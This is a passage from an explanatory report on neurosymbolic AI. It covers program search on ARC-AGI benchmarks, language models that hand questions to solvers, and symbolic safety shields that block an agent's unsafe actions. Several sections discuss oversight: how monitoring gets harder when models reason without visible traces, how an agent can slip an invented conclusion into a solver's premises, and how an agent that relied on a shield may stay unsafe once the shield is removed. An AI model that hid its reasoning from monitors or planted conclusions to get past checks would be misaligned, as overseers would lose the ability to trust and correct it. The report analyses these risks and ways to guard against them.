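A list of 100 operations is easy to reach. Recolouring alone has 90 versions, since any of ten colours can change into any of the other nine, and ten operations such as mirroring and cropping make up the rest. The number of possible programs is then 100ⁿ for n steps. If a computer could test a million programs a second, trying them all would take this long:

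| Steps in the program | Possible programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 8 | 10 quadrillion | 317 years |
| 10 | 100 quintillion | 3.2 million years |

Enlarging the language to 200 operations would multiply the number of ten-step programs by about a thousand. A designer therefore has to choose between a small language that can't express many of the rules and a large one that no computer can search completely.

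Researchers usually respond by guiding the search, but guidance alone has not been enough. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a solver that imitates human intuition to guide its search. It did 235 times better than brute force, but solved only 3.5% of version 1's evaluation puzzles. Barbadillo (2025), in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, used a network to propose programs and kept training it during the search. A program that produces the wrong grid is still correct for a puzzle whose answer is that grid, so failed programs also became training examples. With the same number of attempts, this method beat search without the extra training, but it solved none of version 2's private puzzles.

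### AlexNot: program search without a network

Case and Danger built AlexNot to find out how far a system could get without a neural network. It runs an evolutionary search over human-readable programs, keeping a collection of candidates, altering the better ones and dropping the worse. Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot favours programs that compress the examples well and keeps a range of plausible programs instead of only the best one.

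On version 2's public set, AlexNot scored 13.33%, or 16 of 120 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, so the whole set cost less than half a cent. This assumes a processor core costs about 0.4 cents an hour. At ten times that price, the set would still cost less than five cents.

Case and Danger call the score "on par" with the top three private scores of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The comparison may favor AlexNot, since its developers could look at the public puzzles. The 2025 winner, NVARC, built by a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 a puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). NVARC trains its network further on each new puzzle's examples, and on altered copies of them, before it predicts an answer.

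Combining AlexNot with NVARC gave 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which is better evidence than the public score because contestants can't see the leaderboard's puzzles. IntuitionLabs lists 27.64% for NVARC alone, apparently on the same leaderboard, so AlexNot added about four percentage points, or five puzzles. Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods together are better than either alone. The result shows that AlexNot solves some puzzles NVARC misses, but any two systems that make different mistakes can gain from being combined, so a second neural system might have added as much.

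AlexNot starts with a lot of human knowledge, all of which its developers had to write as code, including the operations available to its programs, the pattern-matchers and the preference for simplicity. The price per puzzle excludes this work, some of which Case and Danger did with help from Anthropic's Claude models. Supplying core knowledge is within the spirit of the test, since people are assumed to have it too. But AlexNot did not learn this knowledge, just as DeepProbLog did not learn its rule for addition, so the low cost is evidence only of efficient search.

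### Small networks trained on the puzzles

Some neural systems are also very small. The Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as AlphaGeometry's language model. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working values, and repeatedly passes both through the same network to improve the draft. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. The earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, scored 2.0% on version 2, according to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*.

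CompressARC uses the same compression principle as AlexNot, but with a neural network. It trains a new network on each puzzle and uses no other data. It scored between 20% and 34% on version 1 and about 4% on version 2. ARC Prize describes such networks as programs written in weights, because training searches for parameters that carry out the rule rather than for a list of operations. The drawback is that nobody can read the rule afterwards.

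These networks can also be cheap to train. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in 90 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Version 1's public evaluation set has 400 puzzles, so the cost was about 0.17 cents per puzzle. That is roughly 50 times AlexNot's cost rather than 5,000 times, although version 1 is easier. On version 2, Vakde's network scored 7%, about half of AlexNot's score.

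Results have improved quickly since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the version 2 leaderboard in the 2026 contest. This is more than AlexNot and NVARC achieved together.

### Language models that write the programs

Another way to avoid trying every combination of operations is to give a language model the examples and have it write programs that seem likely to work. It can use an ordinary programming language such as Python, so nobody has to design a special one. The computer then runs each program on the examples, which shows exactly where it fails.

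Early systems needed many attempts. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had a model write and refine thousands of programs per puzzle, and scored 43.0% on version 1 in a run that cost $40,000. Six months later, Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% for $2,900 by evolving the programs, according to ARC Prize. Another system, SOAR, trained its language model on its own past searches and reached 52%.

In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman then replaced Python with plain English. The system had the language model Grok-4 write 30 sets of instructions for each puzzle, then up to ten revisions of the best. English can describe rules that are awkward to code, but a language model has to carry out the instructions, which is less reliable than running a program.

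Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that evolving programs doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models on version 2. The method's best score was 34% with openly available models and 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. IntuitionLabs lists 77.1% for the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The two Gemini scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but they suggest that program search still helps a strong model, by a smaller factor.

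Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. By December 2026 the system had scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard within the twelve-hour limit. Several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, then another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. To fit the model onto four graphics cards, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of design, training and engineering choices rather than to any single component.

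Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the private set, compared with 24.03% for NVARC a year earlier. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%.

These systems relied heavily on the language model to propose good candidate programs. Barbadillo's guided search applied the same exact test to each program but solved no private puzzles, so a test is of little use without good candidates. A sufficiently strong model may not need a purpose-built search. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on version 2, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

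### Games without instructions

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best large model scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts and found that models often identified the effect of a single action correctly but misinterpreted the game as a whole. By July the best score was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Its provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that the model's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The model still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning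 setting was "none".

GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mixed the two harnesses.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games with little practice, though it had already undergone an enormous amount of training. With the adapter, at its maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

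The model's notes look much like symbolic AI. In one game it invented a shorthand for the state of a mechanism and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Marcus (2026), who had argued for symbolic models of the world for years, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was.

The notes support Marcus's view that symbols are useful for such tasks. They are weaker evidence for building a separate symbolic component, because a large network produced the notation and no outside program enforced its rules. The notes also don't prove that the model chose its moves by following them. In a different test that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra came closer to a neurosymbolic system by writing a maze solver and a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

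Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence that an explicit program helps. Their harness, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's test. Better memory probably explains part of the gain, since OpenAI roughly tripled its scores by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. The scoring was also generous, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize has not verified the scores.

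### Cost, top score and generality

These costs are for version 2. Chen's and Frieder's systems ran under the contest's computing limits, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

| System | Puzzle set | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Public | 7.8% | about $2.10 |
| NVARC | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
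| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq, December 2025 | Semi-private | 54% | about $30 |
| Frieder's agents | Semi-private | 87.22% | up to about $0.42 |
| Chen's system | Private | 91.25% | up to about $0.42 |

AlexNot is by far the cheapest, even per puzzle solved, at about $0.00026 compared with $0.83 for NVARC and at most $0.46 for Chen's system. This makes it a sensible first step for any puzzle it can solve, but it is unclear whether spending more would raise its score much. In the toy language above, a blind search with a hundred times as much computing power can cover programs only one step longer. AlexNot's search is not blind, but the number of possible programs still grows with length in the same way.

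Large models are still expensive to run on version 3. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* counts 55 semi-private games, so each game cost about $342. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each completed. Here too, contest entrants have found cheaper methods. Frieder's agents scored 75.56% on the version 3 leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours.

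Scaled models have the top scores on both versions of ARC-AGI. No system without a large network scores close to them on version 2, and the contest winners narrowed the gap mainly after good language models became small enough to run on their hardware. Running programs has helped many of these systems, so the results support combining the two approaches more than replacing one with the other.

Generality is harder to judge. The large models that solve these puzzles also write software and prove theorems, which no small puzzle network does. AlexNot's method has some use beyond puzzles, as a version called AlexNot-ODE recovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. For version 3, Case and Danger offer only design sketches. Poetiq's system has a language model write and repair code for each puzzle, and critics objected that its solver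 was specific to ARC. According to The Decoder, Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but the larger system behind it is general.

Models that score high on version 2 can still score low on version 3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Part of that difference may come from the harness. Version 3 is also a narrow test, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. For this reason, ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra's result does not amount to artificial general intelligence. It is planning a fourth version about inventing new ideas.

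## Language models that call solvers and write programs

Everyday chatbots and coding assistants now work much like the ARC systems in which a language model writes a program and an ordinary computer runs it. This is the most common hybrid of neural networks and symbolic methods in use, though researchers dispute whether it counts as neurosymbolic. The program computes exactly, so many of the remaining errors arise when the model translates the question into a program. In CPUNeSy, a research system from September 2026, a solver raised accuracy on multi-step legal questions from 88% to 99%. But on a public set of questions about contracts, about one in eight of the system's certified answers was wrong.

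### From a question to a program

Suppose a shop sells pens at £1.35 each, with 15% off orders of more than 200, and a customer wants 248. A language model can predict the digits of the total one after another, as it predicts any other text. It can also write "248 * 1.35 * 0.85" and have Python work it out, which gives £284.58 every time. The PAL (Program-Aided Language model) project uses the second method. The model turns a problem into Python code, Python runs it, and the model puts the result into words. OpenAI began offering a similar feature, code interpreter, in 2023.

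For questions of logic, the model writes facts and rules instead of arithmetic. Logic-LM, also from 2023, passes these to a solver, a program that works out whether a conclusion follows from them. The tool returns an error message if the code or formula is badly formed, and the model can try again. But if the code or formula is well formed and expresses a different question from the one asked, the tool returns an answer without signaling a problem.

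### When the solver is right and the translation is wrong

Suppose a shop's refund policy reads, "Customers can have a refund only if they return the item within 30 days." Ana returned her kettle after 10 days and asks a chatbot whether the shop owes her a refund. The policy doesn't settle this, because returning the kettle in time is necessary but the shop may also require a receipt.

| | Correct translation | Wrong translation |
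|---|---|---|
| Rule | If a customer gets a refund, the return was within 30 days | If the return was within 30 days, the customer gets a refund |
| Fact | Ana returned the kettle within 30 days | Ana returned the kettle within 30 days |
| Solver's result | Neither "refund" nor "no refund" follows | Ana gets a refund |

The model has turned "only if" into "if". The solver made no mistake, and could even supply a formal proof of its conclusion.

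Now suppose Ben returned his kettle after 40 days. Under the correct rule, he gets no refund. The reversed rule can't prove that he is owed one, and many logic programs treat whatever they can't prove as false, so they would also answer "no refund". Testing the system on Ben's case alone would miss the fault, much as label accuracy can miss a reasoning shortcut. *LEANGUARD* (2026) mentions recent work on a trained checker for this kind of error, in which the translation is wrong but the solver's verdict stays the same.

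Real translation errors can be much cruder. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a 2023 test by Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, a decades-long project to write common sense as logic. They asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's language a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular date. The translation looked right at first, but it made the date the thing that touched the blue object. Current models are far better at such translation, so the example is a poor guide to how often they fail at it.

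*Position* (2026) argues that certified correctness needs a symbolic checker. It treats the translator as part of the system that proposes answers, so that an exact checker at the end guarantees every step it accepts, whoever wrote the formula. That is true of the steps, but an exact checker would still have certified Ana's refund, because the error was in a premise. The paper is more convincing when it argues against using a second neural network as the judge, which would sometimes accept invalid steps, so the system would no longer guarantee even that the steps are valid.

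### The dispute over credit

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus argues that the leading AI companies have adopted the hybrid approach without admitting it. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer, had mocked such hybrids in 2018, saying that recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that a model calling Python literally has a program inside. He cites OpenAI's o3, which used code to draw valid crossword grids while a version of ChatGPT without code produced non-words, and xAI's Grok 4, which scored much higher on a hard exam when it could use tools. Chollet, the creator of ARC, shares Marcus's definition and calls the combination of a language model and a code interpreter obviously neurosymbolic.

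In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He bases this on leaked source code with a 3,167-line file at its centre, much of which is an if-then structure with 486 branch points.

Critics regard these systems as scaled networks that call ordinary software. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter said the essay under discussion "looks like a surrender". The commenter added that if access to Python is a victory for Marcus's side, AI companies have been winning since 2022. Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, told the journal Nature in 2025 that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". That objection applies poorly to Python, because an interpreter contains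 no hand-made knowledge of law or medicine, and the network controls how it is used.

Part of the disagreement is about the word. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, offer a mathematical definition. A neurosymbolic model needs a logical language, a rule for evaluating its sentences in any given situation, and a belief function, often a neural network, that gives each situation a weight. To answer a question, the system computes

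F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a sentence and ω is one possible situation, which gives every symbol a value. In the simplest case, l is 1 if the sentence is true in that situation and 0 if it is false. The weight is b, and m specifies how to add up the situations. If there are finitely many situations, the integral is a sum. In DeepProbLog's digit task, for example, φ could be "the two digits add up to 3" and each ω is a pair of digits. Then l is 1 for pairs that add up to 3 and 0 for the rest, and b is the network's probability for each pair.

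De Smet and De Raedt list 26 systems that their definition covers, and none is a language model calling a tool. One could stretch it to include some of these:

| System | Marcus's usage | De Smet and De Raedt's definition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Neurosymbolic | Neurosymbolic |
| Language model that writes formulas for a logic solver | Neurosymbolic | Arguably, if its translation counts as a belief with all its weight on one reading |
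| Language model that calls Python | Neurosymbolic | Not in any obvious way |
| Claude Code's if-then structure | Neurosymbolic | Not in any obvious way |
| GPT-2, an early language model without tools | Not neurosymbolic | Not neurosymbolic |

The critics are therefore right that tool use is quite different from what many neurosymbolic researchers have built. But the definition doesn't settle whether tool use counts as neurosymbolic. De Smet and De Raedt include two systems whose symbols lack a strictly logical meaning, and they acknowledge that this leaves open what makes a system really symbolic. Belle and Marcus concede in a footnote that people debate whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver.

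To measure how much the model and the tool each contribute, researchers need to test the same model without the tool, then a different model with the same tool. Marcus's essay on Claude Code reports neither comparison, so it does not support his claim about scaling. He is more careful in the 2025 essay, where he says that adding an interpreter to a language model may not be enough and that the network can still write faulty code for unfamiliar problems.

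### What a solver adds

Marcus's main evidence was Grok 4's result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions. Scientific American reports that the model scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools. Those tools included web search as well as code, so some of the gain may have come from looking up facts.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, separate the components more carefully. They observe that a model can reach the same wrong answer by inventing a step in its reasoning or by writing the invented step into the solver's premises, so that the solver returns it as a conclusion. CPUNeSy therefore restricts what the model may write.

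One of its test questions asks whether Zhou may claim damages from Chen, after both signed a form agreeing to conclude a service contract within thirty days and Chen then refused without cause. The model reads the story and lists facts in a fixed vocabulary, such as "the form provides for a future contract" and "Chen refuses to conclude it". It is not allowed to list "Zhou may claim damages", because that has to come from a rule. The model does this twice, and the system gives no answer if the two attempts disagree. Otherwise, a solver applies three rules from Chinese contract law to infer that the form is a preliminary contract, that Chen has broken the duty it created, and that Zhou may claim damages. The model then puts the answer into words.

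Li and colleagues tested this on 240 questions that take two to four such steps. Half were traps in which one link in the chain was missing. These are the percentages of correct answers, with a refusal counted as an error:

| System | All questions | Traps |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Model given the relevant rules as text | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| Logic-LM | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| Solver with one translation | 98.8% | 99.2% |
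| Full CPUNeSy | 97.1% | 98.3% |

The figures imply that the model alone got every ordinary question right and made all its errors on the traps, where it reasoned as if the missing link were present. Giving the purely neural versions two to three times as much computation did not raise them above 80% on the traps. Adding the solver nearly eliminated the errors.

CPUNeSy's additional checks did not make the system more accurate overall. Compared with the solver alone, they prevented two wrong answers and added six refusals, while roughly doubling the time per question. The full system gave 233 answers, none of them wrong. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

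The test suits a solver well. The legal rules were already in logical form, so the model only had to extract facts from short stories. The correct answers also appear to follow from the same encoded rules that the solver ran. The test leaves out how the rules apply to unusual facts, which a court would also have to consider.

With the same rules and solver, results varied widely between models. CPUNeSy beat the better purely neural version by 9.2 percentage points with K3 and matched it with GLM-5.2. With an older DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-72B, it did 7.9 points worse. This is the best evidence on the dispute over credit. The solver prevented skipped steps, but it helped only when the network translated well enough, and scaling and further training can improve translation.

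### Why asking twice is not enough

Repeating the translation catches careless slips. If each of two attempts led to a wrong yes-or-no answer 10% of the time, independently, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But a sentence that misleads the model once may mislead it every time. Li and colleagues prove a bound for a system that makes k translations and takes the majority answer:

error rate ≤ β + e^(−2kδ²)

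Here β is the share of questions on which the translations tend to make the same mistake. On the rest, each translation leads to the right answer with a probability of at least ½ + δ. If β is 5% and δ is 0.4, twenty translations reduce the second term to about 0.2%, but the 5% remains. They also prove a lower bound that approaches β as k grows, so more translations cannot remove the shared mistakes.

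The legal test shows the same pattern. When the model could use any terms, at least one of its two translations led to a wrong answer on 11 questions, and both did on nine of them. In some of these errors, the model had written the desired conclusion down as a fact. When Li and colleagues restricted the vocabulary, four questions had one wrong translation and none had two. Restricting the vocabulary seems to have helped more than asking the model again, although the facts the model proposed also differed between the two sets of runs.

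In those runs, the restriction was only a prompt instruction, which the model happened to follow. Li and colleagues separately tested a gate that enforced the restriction by inserting the forbidden conclusion into the facts for all 120 traps. The gate rejected every insertion, while the solver without a gate accepted them all.

### Unchecked answers and certified mistakes

When CPUNeSy withholds an answer, an operator can have the same model answer without the solver and label the result as uncertified. Li and colleagues tried this on 1,100 medical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes:

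| | Seed 2.0 Lite | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the formulas, correct on all questions | 76.2% | 85.5% |
| Share of questions CPUNeSy answered through the solver | 78.0% | 66.6% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy of the unchecked answers to the rest | 80.2% | 80.7% |
| Both kinds together, correct on all questions | 90.1% | 90.4% |

The fourth row is calculated from the published counts. Adding unchecked answers gives the best overall score, but those answers were wrong about three to four times as often as the others. A doctor who sees only the 90% figure would not know which answers to distrust, so whoever uses a result needs to see the label showing whether it was checked.

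All 55 calculators gave the correct result whenever they received the correct inputs, so the errors that got through the solver came from the model's reading of the notes.

ContractNLI, a public set of questions about the contents of contracts, was harder. Even with unchecked answers included, CPUNeSy scored 84.9% and 83.3% with the two models, compared with 79.6% and 79.9% for the models alone. Logic-LM scored 0% with both. Guessing among the three possible answers would score higher, so Logic-LM probably produced no usable answers.

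For this test, Li and colleagues had a language model check each extracted fact against the contract a second time. With DeepSeek, the check withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers on which both attempts had agreed, along with 51 correct ones. With Seed, it withheld only 8 of 128, along with 14 correct ones. Among the answers that then carried a certificate, 12.0% were wrong with DeepSeek and 12.8% with Seed, about the same as among all the answers the system gave. A certificate here means that the conclusion follows from the accepted facts. Li and colleagues state that it does not guarantee that the facts match the contract, though readers of a contract could easily assume it does.

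### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a similar check to companies that run chatbots. A customer uploads a document such as a leave policy, and a language model turns it into formal rules. The service then translates each chatbot answer into the same logic, and a solver checks whether it agrees with the rules. *VERAFI* (2025) says the product implements a method by Bayless and colleagues, which stores a plain-language version beside each formal rule.

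Three AWS announcements claim up to 99% accuracy for Automated Reasoning checks. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) makes the claim in its title, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the number. "Up to" makes 99% a best case, so a customer can't infer from it what accuracy to expect with a different policy.

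The product has some research behind it. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that the system built by Bayless and colleagues exceeded 99% soundness on their own benchmarks, meaning that it almost never approved an invalid statement. That is valuable, but it doesn't mean the system is right 99% of the time, because it can also fail to confirm valid statements. Suppose a chatbot gives 800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, and a checker approves 400 of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones. The checker has let through only 0.5% of the wrong answers but failed to confirm half of the correct ones. No outside test of the commercial service appears to have been published, so its accuracy on customers' own documents is unknown.

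The service also has limits that accuracy figures would not show. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) explains that the service needs precise, formal rules and can't handle ambiguity or decisions that call for human judgement. For example, it is well suited to a rule that staff get 20 days of leave, but not to a rule that managers should treat requests "reasonably".

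Other systems represent uncertainty explicitly. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a network estimates the probability that each condition in a safety policy applies to a request and its answer, and ProbLog, the language on which DeepProbLog is built, combines the estimates. On a test of safe and unsafe requests, the system complied with fewer unsafe ones than either the model alone or a language model acting as judge, but it also refused more harmless ones. People can see which condition led to a refusal, so mistaken refusals are easier to trace.

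### What people can read and rerun

A tool call leaves something that people can inspect. In the refund example, anyone who reads the formal rule beside the policy can see that it is the wrong way round. They can correct it, rerun the solver and get the right answer without knowing why the model made the mistake. They can also rerun the code with different inputs to look for faults. This is a safety advantage over an answer that a network produces in one go.

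The advantage depends on someone checking the formal logic, which few users can read. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* describes Astrogator, a system that checks generated code against a statement of what the code should do. The statement is in a language meant to be precise enough for a verifier and simple enough for a user to confirm. The plain-language rules in Bayless and colleagues' method could also help users check, if they match the formal rules.

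Symbolic code is not always easy to follow, either. Marcus calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess" and says that o3 only sometimes shows the code it runs. Not every version of CPUNeSy saved a full record for each answer. Li and colleagues later reconstructed the three-step derivation about Chen and Zhou from the stored facts and fixed rules.

The log of tool calls also doesn't show why the network used a tool, passed on certain facts or reported the result as it did, even when the calculation is correct. If the model leaves out an inconvenient fact, the solver's work will still look flawless. Written reasoning can sometimes help an overseer notice such an omission, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A readable program is therefore good evidence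 of how the system computed an answer, but much weaker evidence of the model's goals.

Developers can take some of these choices away from the network by requiring a solver call for certain kinds of question, withholding any answer that lacks one, and showing users the solver's result instead of the model's summary of it. The network would still write the translation, so for important decisions someone has to check the extracted facts against the original document.

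## Safety shields: symbolic rules that block actions

A shield is a program that checks each action an AI system is about to take and blocks any that could break a stated rule, whereas the solvers described in the last section check a chatbot's answers. Shields can prevent accidents during training as well as afterwards. In the original 2017 experiments, shielded agents followed their rules and usually learned at least as well as unshielded ones. However, those agents worked in small simulated worlds, and their shields received correct information. Some researchers want to extend the idea to give a mathematical guarantee of safety for powerful AI. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme with that aim, but the programme now concentrates on using AI to produce verified software.

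### Working out which actions to block

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and learns by trial and error to use as little energy as possible. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

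The designer first writes these rules in temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. The symbol G means "always" and X means "at the next step". With steps of one second, the rule about closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it has to stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The designer also needs a model of the tank, but a rough one is enough. It contains the limits on the flows and leaves out how energy use depends on the water level, which the agent can learn for itself. A program then treats the problem as a game. One player sets the valve, and an opponent chooses any flows that the model allows. The program starts with every state that breaks no rule and keeps removing states from which the opponent could force a violation:

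W₀ = all states that break no rule

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ that have at least one action after which every possible next state is also in Wₖ

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states are those from which the agent can keep following the rules indefinitely. The shield then allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in this set.

For the tank, the shield treats any level below 1 litre or above 99 as unsafe. Suppose the valve is open at 98 litres and has to stay open for one more second. The level could reach 100, so the program removes that state. It then removes 96 litres with two seconds to go, because that could lead to 98 with one to go. For the same reason, it forbids opening the valve at 94. Working through the other cases in whole litres gives these rules for a valve that has kept its setting for three seconds:

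| Valve | Level in litres | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Opening only |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | Either setting |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | Staying closed only |
| Open | 1 to 3 | Staying open only |
| Open | 4 to 97 | Either setting |
| Open | 98 to 99 | Closing only |

The limits of 4 and 93 litres follow from the flows and the three-second rule; the specification doesn't state them. Opening the valve at 93 litres can add 6 litres before it may close again, and closing it at 4 litres can lose 3 litres before it may reopen. The complete game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

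A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace any unsafe action with a safe one. Replacement also works with an agent that has finished training, and nobody has to understand how that agent makes its decisions.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

Developers could instead deduct points whenever the agent breaks a rule, but Marra and colleagues point out that a penalty only encourages compliance, whereas a shield enforces it. Suppose a delivery robot gains 10 points by taking a shortcut that carries a 1% risk of hitting someone. If the penalty for a collision is 500 points, the expected loss is 5 points, so the robot still scores higher on average by taking the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 2,000 points makes the expected loss 20 points, which outweighs the gain, but the robot has to experience collisions, at least in simulation,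 to learn this.

A very large penalty can also interfere with learning. In one of the 2017 experiments, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, while a shielded agent did.

However, the shield has to stay on after training. If it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent still collects the reward, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even punishing those proposals does not guarantee that the agent will stop making them. An operator who later switches off the shield to save time may be left with an agent that never learned to behave safely.

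### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank and in several simple simulations. In one, a robot on a 9 by 9 grid had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. When the shield rejected an action, the agent could learn about both the rejected action and its replacement.

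Performance depended on how the agent and shield interacted. On a larger grid with a moving opponent, the agent found the best route only when it gave the shield a ranked list of three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones. With a single proposal, or with penalties, it settled on a worse route.

A simulated car learning to drive around a block without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, but it never crashed with one. In the video game Seaquest, the agent controlled a submarine that had to surface before its oxygen ran out and could not surface early unless it had picked up a diver. The shield enforced both rules without changing the agent's score.

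These results show that the logic works, but they are weak evidence about real machines. The Seaquest agent learned from images of the screen, while its shield took the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. The shields for the two grids used exact models. Most of the rules also helped the agent towards its goal, since a crashed car earns no reward, so the tests provide little evidence of how much reward an agent loses when a rule conflicts with its goal. Alshiekh and colleagues published reward curves rather than counts of violations, so the size of the safety gain is hard to judge.

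### What the guarantee rests on

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the specification and block an action only when it could lead to a violation under the model. This proof ensures safety in practice only if the specification, the model and the information the shield receives are all correct, and in the tank example any of the three could be wrong.

The specification does not cover temperature, so the shield would let the agent scald someone. The model could also be wrong. If the inlet can actually deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102. If the inlet never delivers more than 1.2 litres a second, the model is overcautious, and the shield forbids opening the valve at 95 litres even though doing so is harmless. If a faulty gauge shows 90 litres when the tank holds 96, the shield will allow the valve to open, and the tank may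 overflow.

The method can also fail when the model is wrong. The shield only has to work in an environment that fits the model, so the method counts any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the shield. If such behaviour occurs, a shield built exactly this way stops restricting the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends that self-driving cars have separate monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup if they do not.

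Small error rates add up quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe under that model will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The same calculation applies to perception. Suppose a shield never makes a mistake, but the network that tells it what is on the road misreads one state in a thousand, independently each time. At ten readings a second, the chance of at least one misreading is:

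| Readings | Driving time | Chance of a misreading |
|---|---|---|
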